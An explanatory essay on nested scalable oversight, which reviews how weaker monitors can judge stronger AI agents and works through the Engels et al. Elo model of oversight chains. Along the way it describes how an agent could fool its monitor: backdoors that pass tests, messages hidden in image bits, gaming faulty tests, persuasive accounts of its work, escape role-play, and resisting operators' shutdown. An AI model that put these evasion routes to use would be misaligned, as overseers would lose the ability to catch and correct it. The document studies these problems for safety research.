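# Nested oversight of stronger AI agents by weaker monitors, and what a monitor can learn about an agent's goals

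## The problem of overseeing an agent more capable than its monitor

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems reliably even as they become more capable than the people overseeing them. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a reference entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, mentions two common arrangements. In one, a group of weaker AI systems supervises a stronger one. In the other, AI systems argue against each other in a debate that only one can win. Nested scalable oversight repeats the first arrangement. A trusted weak system oversees a stronger one, which, once accepted, oversees a system stronger still.

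At every link in such a chain, a less capable system has to judge a more capable one. This is difficult partly because the judge may not be capable enough, but some of the difficulty would remain even if the judge were the more capable of the two.

### Agents and monitors

The agent is the more capable AI system. It carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages, often over many steps. The monitor is the less capable system that watches the agent and judges its actions or its trustworthiness. A person can be the monitor, but researchers often use another language model.

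Suppose a software firm uses a coding agent. Developers describe a feature, the agent writes the code, and automatic tests run on the result. In training, the agent received a reward each time its code passed. Its monitor is an older, smaller model that the firm trusts but that could not have written the code itself.

How much this monitor can learn depends on what the firm lets it see. At a minimum, it sees the finished code. It may also see the agent's actions, such as which files it opened, which commands it ran and how many times it ran the tests before they passed. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or act, and the monitor may read that too. The firm could also give the monitor access to the agent's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. Activations come closest to showing directly what the agent is doing,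 but they are the hardest to interpret.

The monitor's powers vary as well. It may flag a piece of code for a human to look at, score it, block it before it reaches customers, or accept it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) would divide these powers into two groups. It uses "control" for operational supervision that happens in advance or in real time and aims to prevent failures. It uses "oversight" for supervision that belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, often through detection, repair and incentives to do better next time. A monitor therefore exercises control when it blocks code and oversight when it reviews last week's code. Writers on scalable oversight use "oversight" for both, and that broad sense is more convenient here. Even in the broad sense, the paper's practical point holds that oversight can prevent a failure only if there is some control behind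 it, because a monitor's flags prevent nothing unless someone acts on them.

If the firm feeds the monitor's scores back into the agent's training, the scores become part of the reward, and the monitor shapes the agent it watches.

### Why use a weaker system, and is checking easier than doing?

The reason to use a weaker monitor is that it is easier to trust. A monitor as strong as the agent might catch more, but the firm would probably have the same doubts about it as about the agent. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that anyone who already had a trusted system stronger than the agent would not need this kind of oversight. They list half a dozen research programmes, including iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalisation, that aim to let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. The first overseers are human, and if AI systems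 come to exceed human ability across the board, every human overseer will be in the position of the small model reading code it could not have written.

That position is tolerable only if judging work takes less skill than producing it. This is often true. For example, checking a password is easier than guessing it, and checking a solution to an equation is easier than finding one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online essay, traces the general intuition to problems like these, which computer scientists group in the class NP. But according to the essay, NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so an intuition based on them comes from examples already selected to support it.

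*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics problems, offers some experimental support for this hope. Three language models wrote solutions and then checked their own work step by step, and human annotators marked which steps were correct. The models' rate of correct verdicts was consistently higher than their rate of correct steps, with only a few exceptions, and the paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the best problem-solvers. The result is encouraging but limited. A checker that approved every step would be right on exactly the correct steps, so its rate of correct verdicts would equal the rate of correct steps. Exceeding that rate shows only that the models did better than approving everything. The models also checked their own work, so the experiment did not test a checker weaker than the solver.

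Programs that stop are a clear case where checking is harder than producing. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) helps to explain when to expect checking to be harder. If a question has a single correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check someone else's by comparing the two. If many answers are correct, producing one gets easier, because the producer can pick a simple case and avoid doubtful ones. For example, someone asked for two graphs with different structures can just draw two with different numbers of edges, while the checker must deal with whatever pair is submitted.

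Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so even a monitor that could write the feature itself could not check the agent's code by writing its own version and comparing the two.

The monitor can avoid having to judge every conceivable program by sending back anything it cannot follow and asking for a plainer version. I think this works well with an agent that is trying to be understood, but an agent that is searching for something the monitor will approve gets another attempt with each request.

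How many errors a monitor catches also depends on the model that makes them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measured how much a generator model's accuracy improves when a verifier model filters out its wrong answers. The improvement was largest for generators of weak to medium ability, because the verifier caught a high share of their mistakes, and the paper recommends pairing a weak generator with a strong verifier to save computation. Overseeing a more capable agent means pairing a strong generator with a weaker verifier, and a strong generator's mistakes are harder to spot.

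Training can make an agent's bad work even harder to notice. If reviewers reject the bad work they notice, and training pushes the agent away from whatever they reject, the bad work that remains will be the kind they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research, predicting that optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes will probably not look like human ones, so a reviewer's experience with human colleagues will be a poor guide. Both points apply to the coding agent if the monitor's verdicts become part of its reward.

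### Reward, goal and incentive

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* explains why a firm would train an agent on tests, even though tests are much cruder than what the firm wants. It argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, and the result tracks quality closely and allows solutions to be ranked. Automatic tests are fast and can check many solutions at once, but how closely they track quality depends on who wrote them and what the writer forgot to check.

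Engels and colleagues designed an experiment around that weakness. In their Backdoor Code game, one model inserts a hidden fault into a working Python program. The altered program must still pass the original tests, which the model cannot see, and must give a wrong output on some input that the model names. A second model then reads the code without its comments and judges whether it looks suspicious. Even against the weakest auditors, the strongest attackers did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. Weak auditors were therefore still useful in this game. However, the backdoors were simple and often obvious to a human reader, while real attacks can spread across several files. The game's premise that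 a program can pass every test and still be wrong is its most important part for the coding agent.

Once passing and being correct can come apart, three notions need separating:

- **Reward** is the number that training gives the agent for what it does. For the coding agent, it arrives when the tests pass.
- **Goal** is what the trained agent in fact pursues, which may differ from what training rewarded.
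- **Incentive** is what the agent stands to gain from a particular action, given its goal and its situation.

Saying that an agent has a goal need not imply that it has feelings or an inner life. Taylor et al. (2016), in the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced ML Systems*, say that a system has goals if it is optimising some objective function. The discussion below requires only this definition.

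After training, the coding agent's goal might be to write correct code, to pass tests whether or not the code is correct, or to get the monitor's approval. On an ordinary task, with decent tests and a monitor that approves of code that passes them, the best way to achieve any of these goals is to write correct code. The agent therefore behaves the same way whichever goal it has, and watching it do such tasks for months gives the monitor no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

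The goals lead to different behavior only in unusual situations. Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake, so that correct code fails it. An agent that pursues correct code would leave the test failing or report the mistake. An agent that pursues passing tests would change the code so that it passes the faulty test. An agent that pursues approval would do whichever the monitor prefers, so it might look like either of the others.

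Taylor et al. describe the same difficulty with a robot that is supposed to put food in a room. Training uses a camera, a scale and a human who presses a button when food appears. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from the right angles would satisfy all three. Nothing in the training data distinguishes fooling the sensors from providing food, and they doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will keep up with a very capable system.

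An agent's incentives depend on its goal, but agents with different goals can share an incentive to interfere with their operators. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with two versions of a sandwich-making robot. The first maximises a reward that a human observer gives by pressing a button. If it is capable enough, it has an incentive to seize the button and press it itself. The second wants a sandwich in the room and has no interest in the button. Simply making the sandwich might succeed 99.9% of the time, failing only when somebody steps in and switches the robot off. Preventing such interventions could raise the figure to 99.9999%, so the second robot also has an incentive to interfere with its operators, even though its goal is the one they intended.

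The same could happen with the coding agent. If it finds a correct but unusual algorithm, and the monitor tends to reject unusual algorithms, an agent that wants correct code in the product has a reason to disguise the algorithm as a familiar one. An agent that wants only approval has good reason to write correct code as long as the monitor can reliably tell whether code is correct. Because an agent's conduct can be a misleading guide to its goal, some researchers prefer schemes such as debate, which try to arrange the agent's incentives without first working out its goal.

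### The informed oversight problem

Besides being less capable than the agent, a monitor may not know what the agent knew when producing an output, and may misjudge the output as a result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, identified this second difficulty, which he called the informed oversight problem.

Taylor et al. illustrate the problem with a system that writes novels. Even if the system is less intelligent by most measures than the human who grades it, it could copy an existing novel and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds nothing. A human who compared the two books would see the plagiarism at once. But the system needs only one novel to copy, and the human doesn't know which one it used and may have to search through all of them.

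jessicat, in *Informed oversight*, a LessWrong entry of March 2016, gives a formal statement. An overseer B, the stronger party, values outputs according to a function U. The agent A, the weaker party, produces an output y and receives from B a reward B(y). B would like A to do its best by U. This works if B(y) is what the entry calls an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A, using everything it knows, cannot predict which way B's estimate will err. For every output that A might choose, A then expects the same from B(y) as from U(y), and the output that maximises one maximises the other. But A may have had thoughts, in the course of choosing y, that B never had. If those thoughts reveal that B overrates some particular y, A can expect more reward from producing it than the output is worth.

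Two examples in the entry show how little B's intelligence may help. In the first, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives B only part of its grid, which is valuable if it belongs to some complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's part, so B cannot tell whether that part is valuable. In the second, A produces pictures of cats, and B wants pictures with no secret messages in them. Taylor et al. describe the worst case, in which A encrypts a message with a third party's public key and hides it in the image's least significant bits, which would otherwise be random. Without the matching private key, B has no effective way to tell this picture from an innocent one, however intelligent B is.

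A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry, points out an important difference between the two cases. The Sudoku agent can prove that its fragment is good by showing the rest of the grid, and it is easy to reward it for doing so. The cat-picture agent has no short proof that it is innocent. A short proof exists only if the agent is guilty, and then the agent itself holds it. The coding agent faces both situations. It can help the monitor confirm that a sorting routine sorts, but it cannot as easily show that the rest of its four thousand lines contain nothing it would want to hide.

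Even when the monitor can read the same repository as the agent, it may understand less of what it reads. Training on an enormous number of programs has given the agent a sense of which ones break, much of which nobody has ever put into words. The agent may recognise that a certain function fails under heavy load, while the monitor reads the same code and misses the problem.

The monitor could reject any code it does not understand. But the firm bought a more capable agent to get code that works for reasons a smaller model would not have found, and a strict monitor would discard much of that code. If the monitor instead accepts code because similar code has worked before, it is relying on results as they appear to it, and the agent may have information about why this case is different. Much of the disagreement about weak monitors is over whether there is a tolerable policy between these two.

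Christiano suggested having the agent produce a report with each output to help the overseer evaluate it. The novel-writing agent would list the works it drew on. Training would reward the report for being informative, even where the information lowers the novel's score. Taylor et al. like the idea but point out that nobody knows what form the report should take in general, since a form designed to expose plagiarism may miss an offence that the designers did not think of. The other suggestion, in jessicat's entry, is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. That requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks, which is a lot to ask of a weaker system.

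More money would not obviously help with any of this. Taylor et al. distinguish informed oversight from scalable oversight, which in 2016 meant coping with expensive human feedback. Informed oversight is difficult even when feedback is cheap, because the agent's behaviour is complex and possibly deceptive. Cleo Nardo's *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* (2026) similarly objects that the phrase "hard to verify" lumps together tasks that have little in common. A larger budget helps when a task is merely expensive to check, but it does not help with the encrypted cat picture.

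### Four things a monitor might achieve

People who say a monitor "works" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A monitor's most modest achievement is catching a bad act, which is what the Backdoor Code game measures. The monitor reads a piece of code, finds the backdoor and blocks it. It doesn't need to judge why the backdoor is there, so it can give the same verdict on a sabotaging agent and a careless one.

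Predicting an agent's behaviour is a different skill from identifying its goal. A monitor that has watched the coding agent complete a thousand tasks may predict the next one very accurately without being able to tell which of the three goals explains the pattern. The prediction is good as long as the next task resembles the earlier ones. If the tests contain a mistake for the first time, the pattern is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

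Knowing an agent's goal would give the monitor some of the information it lacks. Methods such as inverse reinforcement learning try to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, by finding what it would have to be pursuing for its actions to make sense. Even if these methods fully succeeded, the monitor would still need to know what the agent believes and what it can do in order to predict its actions. The informed oversight problem is that a monitor may not know this.

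The last achievement is certifying the agent as fit to monitor others, and nested oversight depends on it. The monitor must judge whether the agent is fit for a job it has not yet done. The coding agent has been writing software under supervision. As a monitor, it would review software written by a more capable agent, and whoever appointed it would be less able than it is to notice if it approved the wrong thing. An agent might write software perfectly but monitor badly because its goal was approval all along, or because it has an excellent goal but is poor at finding backdoors in others' code.

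## What makes a monitor innocuous, and what its weakness costs

The software firm trusts its small monitor without having confirmed that the monitor's values are good, because the model seems too limited to do serious harm whatever its values are. An innocuous monitor is one that people trust for this reason alone.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI systems, illustrates such reasons with a diamond owner who need not worry about a robber if the robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal. The paper calls these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. The firm makes an inability argument for its monitor. To trust a monitor for its values, the firm would need a trustworthiness argument. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), this means showing that a system able to carry out a harmful plan will not do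 so, for instance because the plan conflicts with its learned goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and finds no established methods for supporting trustworthiness arguments.

A second copy of the agent would be no easier to trust than the agent itself. The Alignment Forum post *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* points out that if a company doubts whether a model will work without trying to escape, it should also doubt whether the model will report its own escape attempts.

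Even a copy with no hidden aims may judge its own work too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate the same actions in a new conversation and in the conversation where the model had just produced them. In a new conversation, a working software patch got a higher rating than a broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the patch came from an earlier turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when they had just produced it. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the bias, so a copy that starts a new conversation should avoid most of it.

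### The argument from incapacity

The case for an innocuous monitor has four premises:

1. Serious scheming takes a certain level of ability.
2. The model chosen as monitor is below that level.
3. The model makes an honest effort at the job.
4. What the model can see is enough to judge the agent by.

If all four are true, the monitor's approval is evidence that the agent's work is safe. A monitor's inability to scheme supports only part of this, because a model that cannot scheme can still miss a backdoor. The agent's abilities then determine how much damage follows, however harmless the monitor is. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* calls a monitor trustworthy if it does not deliberately withhold an alert at the worst moment, and adds that such a monitor may still be bad at its job.

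The claim that scheming takes ability is plausible. A scheming monitor would behave well in the firm's tests and then keep quiet about the agent when it mattered. To do this, it would have to tell real cases from tests, foresee the consequences of its silence, and prefer them to doing its task. A model that couldn't invent deception could still pick it up from the human writing it learned from. But if it imitates deceit without keeping track of its situation, it will probably do so in tests as well, where the firm can catch it.

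Opportunists are harder to dismiss. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* uses the term for models that behave well until an apparently legitimate opportunity to gain power appears, and that need no plan beforehand. The post describes them as relatively harmless because they are not working against the safety measures, though its author no longer fully endorses the classification. The firm can reduce the opportunities by letting the monitor only read code and raise flags. Its trust in the monitor would then rest partly on these restrictions as well as on the monitor's weakness.

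Developers can test whether a particular model is below the threshold. They can write multiple-choice questions about deceptive strategy and about the model's own circumstances, such as how much of its code people read before running it. They then train the model on some of the questions and score it on the rest. Because the training rewards correct answers, it should be hard for the model to hide an ability it has. But a model that cannot work out a deceptive plan in one step may be able to do so over several pages of reasoning. The test therefore has to allow as much reasoning as the monitor will have in actual use, unless people can read and follow that reasoning.

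A test result showing that a monitor is too weak to be dangerous does not carry over to the next model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* both expect inability arguments to fail as systems become more capable. The firm can keep its old monitor, which will not grow more dangerous with time, but the monitor will fall further behind as the agent improves. Keeping the old monitor also works only for the first link of a nested chain, because each promotion installs a more capable one. Eventually the firm will need a reason other than inability to trust its monitor.

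### Carelessness and persuasion

For a model too weak to scheme, "honest effort" means only that it applies what it learned in training, without a hidden purpose. It may have learned to monitor poorly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict that an agent's sequence of steps will end in harm. Monitors did worse when the individual steps looked innocent. Their reasoning errors included judging each step in isolation and trusting formal, official-looking procedures too much.

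The best reply is that tests reveal carelessness, because a careless monitor has no reason to be more careful during a trial than afterwards. The firm can plant known faults, measure what share the monitor misses, and decide whether that share is acceptable. But the trials have to resemble real use, and Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that whether an agent knows it is being watched affects detection more than what the monitor knows.

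An agent can also present its work with a confident account of the checks it has made. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how such accounts affect language models acting as overseers. Five models used customer reviews to judge whether restaurant recommendations met a user's criteria. Half the recommendations were correct and half violated exactly one criterion. The models saw anything from no account to a detailed walkthrough that falsely claimed to have verified the violated criterion.

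The overseers rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations when there was no account and 100% when the account was most detailed. But they also rejected more of the good ones as the accounts became more elaborate. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), while the two frontier models hardly changed. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described removed much, but not all, of the problem.

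This partly answers the worry about persuasion. The overseer always had a review that exposed the error, so the experiment shows that a confident account does not override visible evidence. Chen and colleagues say the experiment does not cover concealed errors. The accounts also came from a fixed template, and no agent had learned through training which ones are persuasive. Surprisingly, the weaker overseers erred by becoming too suspicious. A coding monitor with that fault would send back a lot of good code, and the firm might soon stop reading its flags.

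### Deference to a system that is usually right

A monitor that knows the agent is usually right has good reason to agree with it, but a monitor that always agrees catches no faults.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of people in roughly this position. They told participants that a language model was correct most of the time, but not always. They chose two-choice questions from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban because few participants would know much about these subjects. The model's own answer was correct for 75% of the questions.

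In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half also read arguments the model had written for both answers. Separately, the researchers told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, still significantly below the 75% people would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Reading both arguments made people defer less and, in an exploratory analysis, made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and neither did the bonus.

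In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer even though the model had given the wrong one at first. In 20 of these, the model switched to the correct answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by probing the model in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

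In the second study, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. This group got 73% right and the other got 74%, which is not a significant difference. Ten other people, who researched the questions without AI assistance, got 73%.

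Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. People who found support for any part of the model's argument may have counted it as support for the conclusion. The list of research questions may have failed simply because most of its questions were unlikely to help. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

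The studies used people, simple forms of assistance and models that are now old, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current AI monitor would perform. But overall accuracy can hide a monitor's failures in other settings too. In the first study, someone who always deferred to the model would have scored higher than the average participant while catching none of the model's mistakes. The firm should score its monitor separately on the agent's faulty code, because that is where the monitor is useful.

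One advantage of an AI monitor over these participants is that it can begin each case with no memory of the agent's record. The firm can also ask for a verdict before showing the monitor the agent's own assessment. But Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator can often guess what a capable system would claim. If the question is whether the system is aligned, for example, its answer is obvious. They also cite evidence of confirmation bias in language models, so replacing people with models may not remove the problem.

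A stronger adviser does not necessarily help either. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which an adviser argued for the correct answer only half the time. Judges agreed more often with more capable advisers, and so became less accurate.

Some earlier results had looked better. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Such a team does well because the person knows things the model does not. A monitor that knows only a subset of what the agent knows could not help in this way.

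### Shared blind spots

A monitor and an agent may have learned from much of the same text, and so may get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

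similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option as well as their final choices.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models, without showing them the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. A judge from another company can therefore still show this bias if it makes similar mistakes.

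They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

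Work from 2026 mostly agrees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had models from three providers forecast 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using a different kind of model as the judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate with those of cheaper, faster decision models, but could not identify the cause.

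Two other papers seem more reassuring. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced judges from the same company as the model being evaluated, and the share of behaviour rated safe changed by at most two percentage points, which was not statistically detectable. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared judges from three companies on about 450 transcripts and found that they favoured their own company's models by 0.01 points on a five-point scale. These results are good reasons not to worry much about favouritism among frontier judges. They are weaker evidence against shared errors, because if every company's models miss the same fault, replacing one judge with another won't change the rating.

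The trend towards similar mistakes concerns models of similar ability, so it may not apply to an innocuous monitor, which is much weaker than its agent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses on pairs with known answers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one. A monitor's weakness may therefore make it less likely to share the agent's blind spots.

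### The trade-off between trust and insight

The small judges in that experiment were right 66% of the time, and the frontier judges 89%. A rough calculation from these averages shows what each kind of judge would contribute as a check on a frontier model:

| Judge checking a frontier model | Share of its wrong choices the judge disputes | Share of its right choices the judge disputes |
|---|---|---|
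| Small open-weight model | 57% | 33% |
| Frontier model from another company | 52% | 6% |

The small judge would dispute slightly more of the mistakes, because it shares fewer of them. It would also dispute a third of the correct choices, and someone would have to work out which objections were sound. Kim and colleagues describe a related effect, in which a judge that relies on its own answers underrates more accurate models because it marks them wrong when they are right and it is mistaken. As the agent improves, a larger share of the monitor's objections will be mistaken in this way.

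How much a monitor's weakness matters depends on the task. On a second set of pairs, from a dataset on safe responses, the frontier judges averaged 68% and the small ones 65%, so weakness made little difference. It would probably matter more for the coding agent, whose work the monitor could not have done itself.

Adding more weak monitors helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Their main group of ten, with a correlation of 0.21, was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to more than five.

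The firm's best innocuous monitor is therefore the most capable model that is clearly unable to scheme. A weaker model would be easier to trust but would catch fewer problems in the agent's code. If the firm used a stronger model, it would catch more problems, but the firm could no longer rely on the model being unable to scheme and would need evidence about its goals.

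## Chains of oversight and their chances of success

Nested scalable oversight (NSO) would let the software firm replace its small monitor without trusting a strong model from the start. The firm would replace each monitor with one only slightly more capable, until it had a monitor close enough in capability to the coding agent to judge its work.

More promotions make each comparison easier, but every promotion is another chance to trust the wrong model. Engels and colleagues quantified this trade-off in an April 2025 paper, which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted that year. Earlier proposals for recursive oversight mostly offered arguments that such a chain was plausible. The paper's standard was the kind of numerical safety limit that other dangerous industries have to meet. American rules, for example, require a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour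 for aircraft and a core-damage rate below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors.

Nobody appears to be running such a chain yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The success rates below therefore come from a calculation based on small experiments.

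### One link as a game

Engels and colleagues treat each link in the chain as a game that one side wins. The monitor plays a role they call the Guard. The agent plays Houdini, whose aim is to defeat the oversight. Each side has an Elo rating, the measure of playing strength that chess players use, and the difference between the ratings gives the odds. If *M* is the monitor's rating and *A* is the agent's, then

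chance that the monitor wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *M*)/400))

A monitor with the same rating as the agent wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it trails by 200 points, 9% if it trails by 400, and 1% if it trails by 800.

To find the ratings, the researchers had language models play against one another as both monitor and agent, and recorded how often each monitor beat each agent. They then fitted two ratings to each model for each game, one for each role, because a model that is good at hiding backdoors may be poor at finding them.

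A model's rating in a particular game is different from its general ability. For general ability, the paper uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The central hypothesis is that general ability *g* determines the game rating *E* in three stretches:

- *E* = *E*₁ when *g* is at or below a threshold *g*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) when *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
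- *E* = *E*₂ when *g* is at or above *g*₂

The lower plateau covers players too weak to play at all. A slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. On the upper plateau, players have nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Between the plateaus, the slope α measures how much game skill a model gains from general ability. With a slope of 1, a model that gains 100 points of general ability also gains 100 points of skill at the game.

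Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models read the rules and wrote programs that played each other. The ratings showed all three stretches, flattening at the top once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the line, possibly because people vote for answers they like as well as for answers that show ability.

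### The four oversight games

The four main games are closer to real oversight. In each one, the important features of the fitted lines are how high each side's rating starts and how steeply it rises with general ability.

In the party game **Mafia**, five villagers act as the monitor and try to find one hidden Mafia member, who acts as the agent. Each night, the Mafia member secretly eliminates a player, and each day, the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by voting out the Mafia member, who wins if only one villager remains. More capable models played both roles better, but capability helped the villagers' detection more than the Mafia member's deception. This pattern might differ in games with several Mafia members or with villagers of unequal ability.

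In **Debate**, the agents are two debaters who argue for opposite answers to a question, and the monitor is a judge who reads the transcript and picks a side. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters won no more often. Results were similar on two other question sets, while on BoolQ neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. A reader of the summary by Engels and colleagues asked whether debate is therefore limited by how well the judge resists deception. On these results it is, since almost all the improvement came from the judge. The setup also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but capable debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

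**Backdoor Code** had the most worrying slopes. Monitors started with a higher rating than attackers, but their rating barely changed as general ability increased, while the attackers' rating rose steeply. If both trends continue, attackers will eventually overtake monitors of the same general ability.

**Wargames** is a role-playing exercise about a fictional company, OpenMind, that is close to building human-level AI. The agent plays OpenMind's AI and tries to escape, while the monitor tries to contain it. Each simulated month, both submit five planned actions to a Narrator, always played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Narrator works out what happens and tells each side only what it would know. After five months, the Narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games.

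Monitors improved with general ability in Wargames, but escaping AIs mostly did not. One reason may be that all the models tried roughly the same strategies. The exercise also depends heavily on the Narrator's imagination. In 12% of transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character who seems to come from a chatbot role-playing site. Winning shows that a model can write an escape plan that convinces the Narrator, but not that it could carry one out.

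### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose the final agent is *G* points above the first monitor in general ability and *D* points above it in game rating. The chain divides *G* into *n* equal steps. The first monitor oversees a model *G*/*n* points more capable, which then monitors a model another *G*/*n* points above it, and so on.

A model changes roles when it is promoted. Its rating as an agent determines how hard it was to oversee, and its rating as a monitor determines how well it oversees the next model. If the monitors' line has slope *m*ₘ and the agents' line has slope *m*ₐ, and the first monitor's game rating is set at zero, then the ratings at link *j*, counting from 0 to *n* − 1, are

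monitor's rating = *j* · *m*ₘ · *G*/*n*

agent's rating = *D* − *m*ₐ · *G* + (*j* + 1) · *m*ₐ · *G*/*n*

The chain succeeds only if the monitor wins at every link, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. The first link is the hardest when the monitors' slope is steeper than the agents', because later monitors are stronger relative to their opponents. If the agents' slope is steeper, the last link is the hardest.

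If both slopes are 1, every link is equally hard, and the formula becomes

*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*)

The term *D* − *G* is the advantage an agent would have over a monitor of the same general ability. If it is negative, the game favours the monitor. The term *G*/*n* is the extra advantage an agent gets from being more capable than its monitor, and it shrinks as the number of steps increases.

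If *G* = 800 and *D* = 400, a monitor equal in ability to the agent is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time. With a single step, the agent's greater ability is worth 800 points, which leaves the monitor 400 points behind.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Agent's rating minus monitor's | Chance of winning each link | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | +400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
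| 2 | 400 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | −133 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | −200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | −240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 80 | −320 | 86.3% | 23.0% |

A second step raises the chance of winning each link from 9% to 50%, so the chance of winning both is about 25%. Further steps help less, since even a monitor as capable as its agent would win only 91% of the time. The best chain in this example has four steps and still fails two times out of three. Beyond that, the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of a smaller capability gap at each link.

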